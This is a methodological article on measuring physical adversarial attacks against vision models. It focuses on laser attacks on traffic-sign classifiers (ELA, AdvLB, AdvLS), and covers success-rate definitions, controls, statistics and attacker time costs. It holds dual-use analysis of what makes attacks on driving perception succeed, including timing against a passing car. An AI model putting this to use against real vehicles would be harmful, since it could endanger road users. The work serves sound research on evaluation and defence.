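Suppose a classifier classifies 80 of 100 signs correctly without an attack. During the attack it misclassifies 50, including the 20 it had already got wrong. If the tester counts all 100 signs, the success rate is 50%. If the tester counts only the signs that were classified correctly beforehand, the attack caused 30 errors among 80 signs, a success rate of 37.5%.

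Published work uses both definitions. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, divides by all adversarial examples. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, divides by the items that the model classified correctly without the attack. Dividing by only the correctly classified items measures how many errors the attack caused. Dividing by all examples gives the model's total error rate under attack, which also matters to a user but should not be credited to the attack.

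The narrower denominator, which counts only images the victim recognises without the attack, can make comparisons between victims unfair. On street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, Liang and colleagues could include only 305 of 999 images for one model, since it often failed to locate the person even without the adversarial patch. Those 305 images were probably easier than average. A more accurate model would be tested on harder images as well, so a tester comparing two victims should also report the rate on images that both recognise. If a victim recognises nothing before the attack, its success rate is undefined, as Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) point out in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Entering zero would make the model look perfectly robust.

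When groups differ in size, the success rate can depend on how it is averaged. If an attack succeeds on 9 of 90 stop signs and 9 of 10 speed limit signs, its success rate is 18% when the signs are pooled and 50% when the two class rates are averaged. *SAIPAS* averages over classes, and *Cortex* distinguishes a rate pooled over attempts from one that gives each case equal weight. Either method can be sensible, but a tester cannot compare one attack's pooled rate with another's class average.

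### Subtracting what any disturbance would do

For a printed patch, the control is often a plain or unoptimised pattern of the same size rather than a random one. Shrestha and colleagues applied such a control to simulated aerial photographs of vehicles with printed designs on top. They defined the net success rate as

net ASR = ASR of the attack − ASR of the control

The raw success rates on four object detectors were between 2.9% and 6.8%, and the controls reached between about a third and nine tenths of those rates. Against the detector FCOS, one optimised design succeeded on 5.3% of vehicles and the control on 4.9%, so the optimisation contributed almost nothing. Without the control, a reader would have taken the 5.3% as a weak success. The same design had a much larger effect on DeepLabv3-R101, a model that labels every pixel, where its success rate was 76.8% and the control's was 17.3%.

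Subtraction can also understate an attack. Suppose a grey patch makes a detector miss 40 of 100 people, and an adversarial patch of the same size makes it miss those 40 and 30 more. The raw rate is 70% and the net rate is 30%. But the adversarial patch could add an effect only on the 60 people the detector still found with the grey patch, and it succeeded on half of them. Liang and colleagues report this measure, here 50%, as the conditional attack success rate. It separates the pattern's effect from that of covering part of the person, but leaves out any cases where the adversarial patch makes detection easier than the grey one does. Readers can calculate all three rates if the tester publishes the outcomes of both conditions for every scene.

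The tester has to apply the same success rule to the control and the attack. A random disturbance may cause many wrong labels but seldom a particular one, so an untargeted control is too demanding for a targeted attack. However, if the model tends to give the same wrong label whenever it is unsure, an attacker who targets that label will get some successes from almost any disturbance, and the tester should count how often the control produces that label too. Likewise, the success rates of two attacks are comparable only if both are targeted or both are untargeted.

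### Frames and encounters

Two hypothetical attacks are each tested on ten drives past a sign, with 20 video frames per drive. Attack A succeeds in 12 scattered frames of every drive. Attack B succeeds in all 20 frames of six drives and in no frames of the other four. Both attacks succeed in 120 of 200 frames.

| Success rule | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all frames | 60% | 60% |
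| Share of drives with at least one success | 100% | 60% |
| Share of drives with 15 successes in a row | 0% | 60% |

If a drive counts as a success when any frame succeeds, its success rate is a K-attempt rate, with K equal to the number of frames. A longer video or a higher frame rate then raises the success rate even if the attack is no better. Requiring several successful frames in a row is closer to what a driving system would need to act on the error, although the right number depends on how that system combines frames. Whether the car stops or fails to stop is a further, system-level measure.

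*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports both the share of successful frames and the length of runs of consecutive successes. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports the share of successful frames in each recorded drive, rather than only one result per scenario.

Even a success rate calculated as a share of frames depends on how the car moves. At a constant frame rate, a car that brakes near the sign records more close views than distant ones, which raises the measured success rate of an attack that works only close up. For that reason, Yuan and Zhang argue against using a single rate to describe a fixed patch. They measure an "operational envelope", the set of distances, angles and other viewing conditions in which the patch succeeds. In a simulation by Shrestha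 and colleagues, success against one model in near-vertical views fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. An average over all heights would depend mainly on how many pictures the tester took at each height.

### Several victims, equal limits

An attack prepared on surrogate models may transfer well to one victim and hardly at all to another. Shrestha and colleagues tested one of their designs on five pixel-labelling models that had a fixed list of classes and were not used to prepare it. The raw success rate was 76.8% on DeepLabv3-R101 and 19.3%, 5.8%, 3.9% and 1.7% on the other four. The mean is 21.5% with DeepLabv3-R101 and 7.7% without it.

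The mean is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who does not know which model the attack will meet, provided that the tested models are equally common on the road. An attacker who needs to succeed against every model should look at the lowest rate, and someone choosing a model to defend should look at the highest. Reporting each victim's rate along with the mean is safest, and the mean should exclude surrogates, the models used to make the attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* excludes them from its mean for simulated driving. Patches succeeded in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames on their surrogates and in 64.7% to 79.4% on other models.

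A fair comparison also requires the same limits on the size, strength and placement of the disturbance for every attack. Liang and colleagues varied the side of their square patch from a quarter of the person's shorter dimension to all of it, and larger patches generally succeeded more often. Doubling the side of a patch quadruples its area, so a seemingly modest difference in size can determine which attack does better. For a beam of light, the tester should fix the maximum power and the area the beam may cover. If a search may place the beam anywhere on the sign, the static and learned attacks should be able to do the same.

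Using patterns of equal size does not make a comparison fair if one attack can fit its pattern to the exact image used to score it. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a printable design separately for each of 24 simulated frames and succeeded on all 24. Their universal printable design, which had to work on every vehicle and from many positions, succeeded on 10 of the same 24 frames, or 41.7%. They describe the separately optimised designs as an upper bound, not an attack, because nobody can print a new design for each video frame. The comparison measures the advantage of knowing the frame in advance, and does not show that search finds better patterns than other methods would with the same knowledge.

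### How many independent observations?

Even a well-defined rate is uncertain when the sample is small. For an observed rate p̂ in n independent trials, the Wilson interval is

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Monteuuis and colleagues prefer it to the simpler normal approximation because it remains valid for rates near 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds in 60 of 100 independent frames, the interval runs from about 50% to 69%.

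Neighbouring video frames are not independent. They show almost the same view, and if the attack succeeds in one it will probably succeed in the next. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the corresponding correlation for repeated attempts on the same problem, which agree more often than attempts on different problems because they share that problem's difficulty. With m frames in each video and a correlation of ρ between frames of the same video, the effective number of observations is

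n_eff = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 100 frames from five videos of 20 frames each, with ρ = 0.47, the denominator is about 10, so the frames carry about as much information as ten independent ones. The interval for a 60% success rate runs from about 31% to 83%, which is too wide to distinguish a weak attack from a strong one. Filming at twice the frame rate would double n without adding much information. More drives would narrow the interval more, preferably on different days and past different signs.

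The tester can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole videos:

1. From the V videos in the test, draw V at random, returning each to the pool after it is drawn. Some videos will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the frames of the videos drawn and calculate the success rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

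This procedure, a cluster bootstrap, preserves the similarity between frames, but it needs a fair number of videos. Shrestha and colleagues had 2,534 test images but only three test vehicles, and resampled by vehicle. The chance of drawing a given vehicle all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% left outside each end of a 95% interval, so the interval can exclude zero only if the attack has an effect on every vehicle. With just one video, every draw is the same, so the interval shrinks to a point even though the result is still uncertain. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* instead compares errors with and without the patch using generalised estimating equations, a regression method that allows for correlated frames within a drive.

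The same caution applies when an attack never succeeds. After zero successes in n independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Shrestha and colleagues printed a design, put it on two model vehicles and took 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights. The design never succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 13.3%. As they note, this does not rule out the 12.1% success rate they found in simulation. The bound may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If each pose counts as one observation, the bound is about 35%.

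An attack's measured success also depends on luck in preparing it, which resampling the videos does not capture. Shrestha and colleagues compared a design restricted to colours their printer could reproduce with one that used an idealised set of colours. In a single run of each, the printable design did better on all six pixel-labelling models with fixed classes. After three runs of each, it was clearly better on only three of the six, and on one the order had reversed. A learned attack can vary in the same way between training runs, so a comparison should include several trained policies, not only several drives with one policy.

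### Testing two attacks on the same scenes

When two attacks face the same scenes, the tester can compare them scene by scene. This removes much of the variation that comes from some scenes being easier than others. Suppose that attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 independent scenes and attack B on 50. These totals are compatible with very different results:

| Outcome on each scene | Case 1 | Case 2 |
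|---|---:|---:|
| Both succeed | 48 | 30 |
| Only A succeeds | 12 | 30 |
| Only B succeeds | 2 | 20 |
| Neither succeeds | 38 | 20 |

McNemar's test uses only the scenes where one attack succeeds and the other fails. If A and B were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any such scene. In case 1, A wins 12 of 14. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence that A is better. In case 2, A wins 30 of 50, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The success rates are 60% and 50% in both cases, so a reader who sees only the rates cannot tell the cases apart.

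For video, the tester should calculate the difference in success rate within each matched pair of drives and resample the pairs. Running McNemar's test on individual frames would again treat nearly identical frames as independent.

Pairing is easy in a simulator, which can repeat a drive exactly, but harder with real objects. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that perfectly matched photographs with and without a patch are difficult to obtain from the air. It compares results image by image in digital tests but uses a different measure outdoors. Shrestha and colleagues came closer to perfect matches by photographing their model vehicles with and without the design from the same position, seconds apart. On a road, the tester can switch between the attacks and the control in random order, so that changes in sunlight or traffic do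 not consistently favour one of them.

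## A controlled comparison: three laser attacks on traffic signs

Sun and colleagues published the final version of Embodied Laser Attack (ELA), a learned laser policy, in 2024. They compared it with two search-based attacks, Adversarial Laser Beam (AdvLB) and Adversarial Laser Spot (AdvLS), on the same simulated traffic signs, and stated that no attack receives label feedback when it strikes. ELA succeeded on about half of the test frames, and the other two on fewer than a tenth. In earlier tests, AdvLB had succeeded on 95% of images and AdvLS on 76%. Both sets of results can be correct because almost every test condition was different.

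### The attacks and the test

ELA accurately estimated where the sign appears in the victim's camera image, with an average IoU between 0.91 and 0.97 depending on the sign. The reinforcement learning used ResNet50, Inception-v3 and EfficientNet as surrogates. During training the policy could try several beams on a frame, but in the test it acted once per frame and got no feedback from the classifier.

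AdvLB, from *Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021), also uses a single beam. It makes small random changes to the beam's settings and keeps those that lower the classifier's score for the correct class. If a search fails, it starts again from new random settings. *Adversarial Laser Spot* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a group of small round spots instead of a beam. Its genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best patterns it has found. Both programs stop as soon as the label changes.

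Sun and colleagues used four signs in the CARLA simulator (stop and the speed limits 30, 60 and 90). For each sign they recorded 3,200 training frames in three simulated towns, with varied sunlight and fog, and one further drive of 100 frames for testing. The classifiers labelled every unaltered test frame correctly, so the light caused any errors during an attack. AdvLB and AdvLS can normally put light anywhere in the image, but here all three attacks had to keep it on the sign. The table shows the share of frames that Inception-v3 misclassified and the average time taken by the optimisation for the searched attacks and by one strike for ELA.

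| Sign | ELA | AdvLB | AdvLS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 60% in 0.22 s | 7% in 13.76 s | 5% in 2.13 s |
| 60 | 33% in 0.18 s | 1% in 18.56 s | 0% in 2.77 s |
| 90 | 76% in 0.20 s | 15% in 7.10 s | 17% in 0.46 s |
| Stop | 40% in 0.13 s | 6% in 14.10 s | 1% in 2.69 s |

The averages over the four signs are 52% for ELA, 7% for AdvLB and 6% for AdvLS. Each sign's 100 frames come from a single drive, so the table covers only four independent encounters.

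### Other classifiers, random beams and outdoor videos

Sun and colleagues also compared ELA with a static attack, a laser beam whose settings they optimised by Expectation over Transformation (EOT). They tested both on three classifiers that they describe as unseen in training. In a separate test, they compared ELA with random beams. They don't say which classifier they attacked in that test, but ELA's four success rates are identical to its rates on ResNet101, so the table lists the random beams under ResNet101.

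| Sign | ResNet101: random | ResNet101: EOT | ResNet101: ELA | DenseNet121: EOT | DenseNet121: ELA | GoogLeNet-V3: EOT | GoogLeNet-V3: ELA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 10% | 13% | 65% | 21% | 73% | 46% | 67% |
| 60 | 13% | 35% | 63% | 9% | 48% | 10% | 39% |
| 90 | 11% | 28% | 52% | 11% | 49% | 26% | 45% |
| Stop | 0% | 1% | 39% | 0% | 16% | 33% | 42% |

ELA outperformed the static beam in all twelve cases, by 9 to 52 percentage points. This fits Sun and colleagues' argument that a beam is too simple for one fixed setting to work well, but they optimised the static beam on only a tenth of the training frames. They added random crops, rotations and blurring, which may not make up for the missing views. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from fixing the beam and how much from using less data.

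The stop sign is the most informative of the four because random beams never changed its label. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested simulated infrared light on images of signs and found that turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign was harder than the other changes it tried, probably because the two kinds of sign look so different. Speed limit signs are easier to confuse with one another, and in the ELA tests most of the misread ones were classified as "70". A targeted test with "70" as the goal would therefore need its own random control.

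In five outdoor videos, one person stood at the side holding a stop sign while another moved towards it with a camera. ELA succeeded on 50%, 44%, 47%, 52% and 68% of the frames. Sun and colleagues write that they "perform our attack on videos", which could mean either that they shone a laser at the sign during filming or that they added the beam to the recorded frames.

Two details favour the second reading. The camera took a new frame every 0.05 seconds, while a decision on the simulated stop sign took 0.13 seconds, so in live use the beam would have lagged two or three frames behind its intended view. The outdoor rates are also higher than the 16% to 42% for the simulated stop sign, although success usually falls when an attack moves from a simulator to a real object. Neither detail is conclusive, because the outdoor hardware or victim may have differed. The paper reports no random control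 or rival attack for these videos. Until someone repeats the test with light that is certainly real, the five rates are better evidence of how the attack performs on real camera footage than of how it performs with a real laser.

### What the searched attacks had achieved before

In 2022, Hu and colleagues compared AdvLB and AdvLS as attacks on ResNet50, using photographs from ImageNet. Each test used 1,000 images that ResNet50 had classified correctly. AdvLB succeeded on 95.1% of them with an average of 834 queries, and AdvLS on 75.8% with an average of 238. Both success rates are based on many attempts per image.

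Duan and colleagues report that AdvLB's success rate rose from 72.8% with one start to 89.6% with 50, 92.2% with 100 and 95.1% with 200. Repeating the search therefore added about 22 points. Even a single start involves many queries, so none of these figures is a one-shot rate.

The closest figure to a one-shot rate in that paper comes from a test without any search. Duan and colleagues put one fixed beam on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and between 34% and 59% counted as successes, depending on the beam's colour. They chose the beam's other settings because those had worked well in earlier experiments, so this is a static attack rather than a random control. They also don't say whether ResNet50 had classified these photographs correctly beforehand. Its accuracy on ordinary images is 78.19%, so about 22 points of each rate may be errors it would make without the beam. On that assumption, the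 beam caused between 12 and 37 points of error, and much of AdvLB's 95.1% success rate would have required neither a search nor feedback.

The AdvLS result is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues write that they generated spots at random in the digital test and used the genetic algorithm in the physical one, but they also describe the digital patterns as optimised. If the spots were random, the 75.8% success rate measures how often at least one of many random patterns works. Their result for green spots suggests that the digital search was weak in either case. With green spots only, AdvLS succeeded on 87.7% of images with 143 queries. The search over all colours could have chosen green every time, but it succeeded less often and needed more queries.

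### Why the drop does not measure feedback

In Sun and colleagues' table, AdvLB's success rate is between 1% and 15% and that of AdvLS between 0% and 17%. It would be natural to conclude that searched attacks lose most of their power when they cannot see the victim's answers. But feedback is only one of the conditions that changed:

| Condition | Earlier ImageNet tests | Comparison with ELA |
|---|---|---|
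| Images | 1,000 unrelated photographs | 100 frames from one simulated drive past each sign |
| Classes | 1,000 categories of object | Traffic signs |
| Victim | ResNet50 | Inception-v3, trained further on simulator frames |
| Area for the light | Whole image | Sign only |
| Feedback | Victim's score after each attempt | None at the strike |
| Attempts that count | Any attempt, with up to 200 restarts for AdvLB | One strike |
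| Image used for scoring | The image that the search worked on | Possibly other frames of the drive |
| Who ran the attack | The researchers who designed it | The designers of a rival attack |

Some of these changes probably matter a great deal. An ImageNet classifier has many similar categories to confuse, such as breeds of dog, while a classifier with perfect accuracy on four simulated signs has an easier task. A beam across the whole photograph can also alter the background. Duan and colleagues found that a fixed beam's success depended strongly on where it crossed the image, so confining the light to the sign removes options that the original attacks had.

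*RFLA* (2023), a searched attack, helps to separate two of the causes. It draws a coloured geometric shape on the image to imitate reflected light, and uses the victim classifier's scores to guide its search. When *RFLA* kept the shape within the sign on 200 images of stop signs, triangles succeeded on 68.5% against one classifier and 100% against another, and hexagons on 97.5% and 100%. An attacker with feedback can therefore still achieve high success rates when the light is confined to the sign. But these shapes can cover more of a sign than a thin beam does, so the same restriction might reduce a beam's success rate more.

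A line is a closer match to AdvLB's beam. On ImageNet photographs, *RFLA*'s lines succeeded on 75.7% of images against the classifier the search queried. The same altered images succeeded between 14% and 27.1% of the time against five other classifiers. Because the images and the light were the same, the average drop of about 57 points comes from the change of classifier. Part of the drop may be due to the search stopping at the first changed label, since images from a longer search might have transferred better.

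The AdvLS results point to a smaller loss. Of the random-colour patterns that had fooled ResNet50, 46.0% also fooled Inception-v3, the model in Sun and colleagues' main table. Multiplying 75.8% by 46.0% gives about 35% of all images. The true figure could be higher, because some patterns that failed on ResNet50 may have worked on Inception-v3. But the 35% also includes photographs that Inception-v3 would have misclassified without any spots.

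Losing the victim's feedback reduced the success rate from 76% to about 18% for one attack and about 35% for the other. Both rates are above the averages of 7% and 6% in the comparison with ELA. The loss of feedback may account for most of the drop to those averages, and some combination of the other changes for the rest. The published figures don't allow a more exact division.

The choice of Inception-v3 as the victim also put AdvLS at a disadvantage. When Hu and colleagues tested the attack's random-colour patterns on seven other classifiers, Inception-v3 was the most resistant, and success on the other six ranged from 63.0% to 95.9%. A table with several victims might have shown better results for AdvLS, though Sun and colleagues present Inception-v3 only as an example, and there is no reason to think they chose it to disadvantage AdvLS.

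### Was AdvLS more robust than AdvLB outdoors?

Hu and colleagues concede that AdvLB had the higher success rate on digital images, but claim that AdvLS is significantly more robust with real light. For an outdoor stop sign seen from the front, they report success rates of 80.56% for AdvLS and 77.40% for AdvLB. They took 108 outdoor images at three angles but don't say how many they took at each angle.

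With 36 images at each angle, the success rates of 80.56%, 77.78% and 41.67% correspond to 29, 28 and 15 successes. The transfer results for the same images confirm these counts. From the front, for example, 10.34% of the successful images also fooled Inception-v3, which is 3 out of 29.

For 29 successes in 36 images, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 65% to 90%, which easily includes AdvLB's rate. One fewer success would have given 77.78%, so the claimed advantage amounts to a single photograph. AdvLB's own rate is uncertain too, since Duan and colleagues give no sample size for their outdoor test. The experiments also used different cameras and numbers of lasers, and AdvLS was tested in daylight, which its designers describe as unsuitable for earlier light attacks. Across all three angles, AdvLS succeeded on 72 of 108 images, or 67%. The data support the claim that AdvLS can work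 in daylight, at least in that setup, but don't show that it is more robust than AdvLB.

### How fair is the comparison with ELA?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks suit different situations, and they took some care to equalise them by keeping all the light on the sign. They call ELA's lower rates acceptable for a plain beam that strikes once. Because AdvLB uses the same form of light as ELA, they attribute ELA's lead over AdvLB to better decisions rather than to its light. The first step of this argument is sound, because if both attacks can use the same beams and ELA finds one that works on 60% of frames of the 30 sign, a lack of effective beams can't explain AdvLB's 7%.

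But ELA may make better decisions because it had better information. Inception-v3, the victim in the main table, was one of the three surrogates in ELA's training, so the policy had learned from thousands of frames how this model responds when a beam hits a sign. ELA received no label during the test, but the table doesn't measure how well it transfers to a model it wasn't trained on. It is less clear whether AdvLB and AdvLS could query Inception-v3 while preparing. Sun and colleagues say that every method had a training phase with interaction, but they don't say which model or frames the AdvLB and AdvLS searches used.

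They also don't say whether the searches ran separately on each of the 100 frames or only once per video. They call both rivals static methods that attack in a fixed way, which suggests that one search result was reused for many frames. If so, the policy had 100 chances to adjust its beam, while the rivals' light stayed the same.

The reported times also suggest that many searches stopped early because they had succeeded on some frame or model, and that their light then failed on the frames or model used for scoring. If each search had run on the frame and model used for scoring, and stopped when the label changed, every failed search would have used its full time limit. AdvLS always failed on the 60 sign and took 2.77 seconds on average, so a full search would take that long. On the 90 sign it failed on 83% of frames, so its average should be at least about 2.3 seconds, but the reported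 average is 0.46 seconds. AdvLB shows a similar discrepancy on the 90 sign, with an average of 7.10 seconds where at least 15.8 would be expected. This remains an inference, because full searches may have taken different times on different signs.

The searched attacks look even weaker next to the random control. Random beams succeeded on 0% to 13% of frames, about the same range as AdvLB and AdvLS. The victim classifiers were apparently different, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a search that does no better than chance has gained nothing from its queries. It also can't have had feedback from the victim classifier during the attack, since even ten random attempts with feedback would probably have succeeded far more often. AdvLB's 7% is therefore consistent with the claim that it had no feedback, but not with a competent search on good surrogates, which should have beaten a random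 beam even without feedback.

A smaller problem is that two of the three "unseen" classifiers may closely resemble surrogates. Sun and colleagues cite the same paper for "GoogLeNet-V3" as for the surrogate Inception-v3, which is the third version of the GoogLeNet design, so the two may have the same architecture. Either the trained models or the tests evidently differed, because ELA's success on the 90 sign was 45% against GoogLeNet-V3 and 76% against Inception-v3. ResNet101 is a deeper version of another surrogate, ResNet50. DenseNet121 is therefore the clearest test of transfer. ELA averaged 46.5% on it, compared with 48.25% on GoogLeNet-V3 and 54.75% on ResNet101, so the similar architectures can't explain most of ELA's success.

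ELA's lead over random beams is still convincing despite these objections. On what appears to be ResNet101, the gap was 55, 50, 41 and 39 points for the four signs. If each drive counts as one observation, the average gap is 46 points, with a 95% interval from about 34 to 58. Training taught the policy to choose beams that work on a model it had not trained on, at least in these simulated towns. ELA's lead over the static beam is also consistent across victims, but the unequal data make its size doubtful. ELA also did better than AdvLB and AdvLS as Sun and colleagues ran them, but this is weak evidence that learned attacks in general succeed more often than searched ones.

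### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Later work on these attacks has mostly dealt with other questions. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) lists ELA and AdvLS together as black-box attacks, although only AdvLS was designed to use the classifier's scores. In *Laser Guard*, Chi and Msahli (2025) built a collection of thousands of images with laser beams and spots, but used it to test a detector, which filtered out about 70% to 75% of the altered street signs. The detector would also be useful in a comparison of attacks, because an attack that changes the label but is detected may not achieve much.

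In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) made static versions of both searched attacks. "Static AdvLB" and "Static AdvLS" use fixed settings because constant adjustment is difficult in real time. The fixed light still reduced recognition accuracy, consistent with Duan and colleagues' test of fixed beams. Solanki and colleagues also focus on defence, and their detector was over 90% accurate.

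Some attacks on newer models still use searches with feedback. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* optimises a triangle of light with a genetic algorithm that queries the target model. The search runs for up to 200 generations of 50 candidates and stops when the correct label no longer ranks first. On 300 photographs, the attack reduced the accuracy of four models that match images with text from 93–98% to 11–36%. The test also included three rival attacks that use light, but not AdvLB, AdvLS or ELA. The attack's success rates can fairly be compared with the original rates for AdvLB, but not with ELA's.

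The closest precedent for a better comparison comes from surgical robotics. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) compares three digital attacks on a robot's camera images: one fixed disturbance for all images, a search on each image, and a trained network that produces a disturbance in one pass. The attacker has access to the robot's control model while training the network, so this does not test transfer to other models. The attacks also face different limits, because the search must keep its disturbance below a fixed size, whereas the network is only penalized for unnatural changes. An experiment with lasers could compare the same three types of attack and apply the same limit to all of them.

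### The missing comparison

To find out why ELA did better, a tester would have to change one condition at a time. The same beam can serve for every attack, with the same colours, widths and brightness, always on the sign. Six versions would be enough:

| Version | Prepared on | When it sets the beam |
|---|---|---|
| Random beam | Nothing | Every frame |
| Static beam (EOT) | Surrogates, all training frames | Once, before all drives |
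| AdvLB, one search per drive | Surrogates, first frame of the drive | Once per drive |
| AdvLB, one search per frame | Surrogates, current frame | Every frame |
| ELA | Surrogates, all training frames | Every frame |
| AdvLB with feedback | Victim, current frame | Every frame |

The two versions of AdvLB that search on every frame differ only in whether they use the victim's outputs or the surrogates', so the gap between their success rates measures how much the victim's feedback helps. The gap between searching once per drive and searching on every frame measures how much adjusting to the view helps. ELA and the static beam use the same data and surrogates, but only ELA adjusts the beam to the scene. Comparing ELA with the per-frame search on surrogates tests whether training on many frames produces better beams than searching directly on the current one.

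The searches on surrogates should run for a number of steps fixed in advance. To connect the results with the earlier ones, the tester could repeat the version with feedback under the original rules, which allow light anywhere in the image and end the search when the label changes. A further run on ImageNet photographs would show how much the results depend on the images.

No victim should share an architecture family with a surrogate. DenseNet121 would qualify, as would a vision transformer, a newer kind of classifier built quite differently from all the models in Sun and colleagues' tests. At least one victim should have been trained on sign images that the attacker doesn't have. Each version should also be tested on the same drives, in towns absent from ELA's training data. If the difference between two attacks had a standard deviation of 20 points across drives, 30 drives would give a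 95% interval of about ±7 points. The tester should also train ELA several times.

Much of this is possible with existing material. Duan and colleagues have released AdvLB's code, their test images and a ResNet50 they trained to resist laser beams. That training reduced AdvLB's success rate from 95.1% to 77.2% and roughly tripled the average number of queries, to 2,576, so the model is a useful extra target. Hu and colleagues have also released code for AdvLS.

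With unlimited time, a search on the surrogates should find beams at least as strong on those surrogates as any the policy selects, because it can tailor them to the frame. Those beams may not be as strong on the victim, since the search can exploit quirks of the surrogates that the victim doesn't share. If the search matched or beat ELA, the advantage of training would be speed. If ELA still did better, training on many frames would have given the policy information about beams that no search on a single frame can find.

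## Measuring time cost across searched, static and learned attacks

A search that takes 14 seconds is much slower than a trained policy that responds in a fifth of a second, but the policy may have needed days of preparation. Which is faster for the attacker depends on how often they use the attack and how soon it has to be ready.

### Where the time goes

An attacker spends time collecting data, training or searching, perceiving the scene, deciding what to do, switching or moving the physical device, and setting it up at the site. Searched, static and learned attacks differ in when the attacker spends this time.

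| | Searched attack | Static attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Little, given a surrogate | Example views, beforehand | Many scenes, beforehand |
| Training or search | In every scene | Once, beforehand | Once, beforehand |
| Perception | In every scene | None | In every scene |
| Decision | Part of the search | None | One pass through a network |
| Physical actuation | In every scene | None once installed | In every scene |
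| Set-up | At every site | At every site | At every site |

Simulations leave out set-up and usually actuation, so those times have to come from field trials, along with the cost in money.

*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little time a physical attack can have for perception, decision and actuation. The researchers attached infrared lamps to a moving plate to disrupt models that estimate motion from pairs of video frames. The camera took 30 frames a second, so the attack had at most 33 milliseconds to compute new brightness settings and send them to the lamps. A genetic algorithm was too slow for this, so they ran it beforehand, stopping the plate at each position until the search finished, and trained a small network on the results. During the attack, the network computed each new set of brightness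 settings from the previous one.

Their search tried its candidates on the real lamps and camera, whose speed limits the search even with a faster computer. If each candidate needs a new frame, 1,000 candidates take at least 33 seconds at 30 frames a second.

### Cost per use and success before a deadline

Let F be the offline cost, meaning all the time spent on data, training and searches before the first encounter. Let d be the average time for each use, including perception, decision, actuation and any set-up that the attacker has to repeat. Over N uses,

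cost per use = F/N + d

If a learned attack has the costs F_L and d_L and a searched attack has F_S and d_S, they cost the same when

N = (F_L − F_S) ÷ (d_S − d_L)

With more uses than this, the learned attack takes less total time. The comparison is fair only if both attacks succeed about equally often. Otherwise, the tester can divide each attack's time per use by its success rate to get the time per success.

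Which attack takes less time can depend entirely on N, the number of samples attacked. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024), which covers tabular data rather than images, divides the time of a query-based attack into α, the time for one query, and β, the time for one optimisation step. With one step per query, n rounds take n(α + β). The paper concludes that transfer attacks take less time per sample, although the attacker has to train extra models. This holds only if the attacker spreads the training time over enough samples.

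The other measure is the probability of success before a deadline D:

P(D) = share of encounters in which the attack is in place within time D and then succeeds

An attack that arrives after the deadline counts as a failure, even if it would have worked on the view it was prepared for. A static pattern already on the sign has no latency, so its P(D) is the same for every deadline.

Time per use matters when testing a model on 10,000 stored images with no deadline. P(D) matters when the question is whether an attack can affect a particular passing car, because a search that ends after the car has passed doesn't help the attacker, however low its time per use. Training time doesn't affect P(D), since a policy that took a month to train can respond as quickly as one that took an hour.

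### The laser timings

For the speed limit 30 sign, Sun and colleagues reported times of 0.22 seconds for their learned policy, ELA, 2.13 seconds for the searched attack AdvLS, and 13.76 seconds for another searched attack, AdvLB. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 3.7, 36 and 229 metres in those times.

Suppose the victim's camera can read the sign only over the last 50 metres, and the attacker can't start until then. The deadline is three seconds. ELA's first beam would be in place with about 46 metres to go. A typical AdvLS search would finish with about 14 metres to go, by which time the view would have changed considerably. A typical AdvLB search would finish long after the car had passed. AdvLB's P(D) for this deadline is therefore at most the 7% it achieved with no deadline, and probably close to zero. Calculating it exactly would require the time of each search, but the published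 times are averages.

ELA's time includes perception, decision and control, but it was measured in a simulator, where no real laser had to move. The times for the searched attacks leave out perception, which slightly favours them. Leaving preparation out of ELA's time favours ELA much more, because its policy needed 3,200 annotated frames for each sign and 100 epochs of training.

Nobody can calculate the break-even point without knowing how long that preparation took, but each hour of it can be compared with the time saved per use. ELA saves 13.54 seconds per use compared with AdvLB, so it takes about 266 uses to make up for an hour of preparation. Compared with AdvLS, it saves 1.91 seconds and needs about 1,900 uses. If a person annotated the 3,200 frames by hand at ten seconds each, that alone would take almost nine hours, and ELA would need about 2,400 uses to make up for it against AdvLB.

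ELA compares better with AdvLB when success rates are included. At rates of 60% for ELA and 7% for AdvLB, ELA makes up for an hour of preparation after about 31 uses. AdvLB's 7% may reflect how Sun and colleagues ran the search, so the estimate of 31 uses is less reliable than the one based on time alone. For a single car, AdvLB needs far less total time than ELA but would still be too late.

### When a search can run beforehand

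If the attacker can photograph or simulate the approach to a sign in advance, the 13.76 seconds count as offline preparation time. The deployment latency is then only the time needed to recognise the situation and switch on a stored result.

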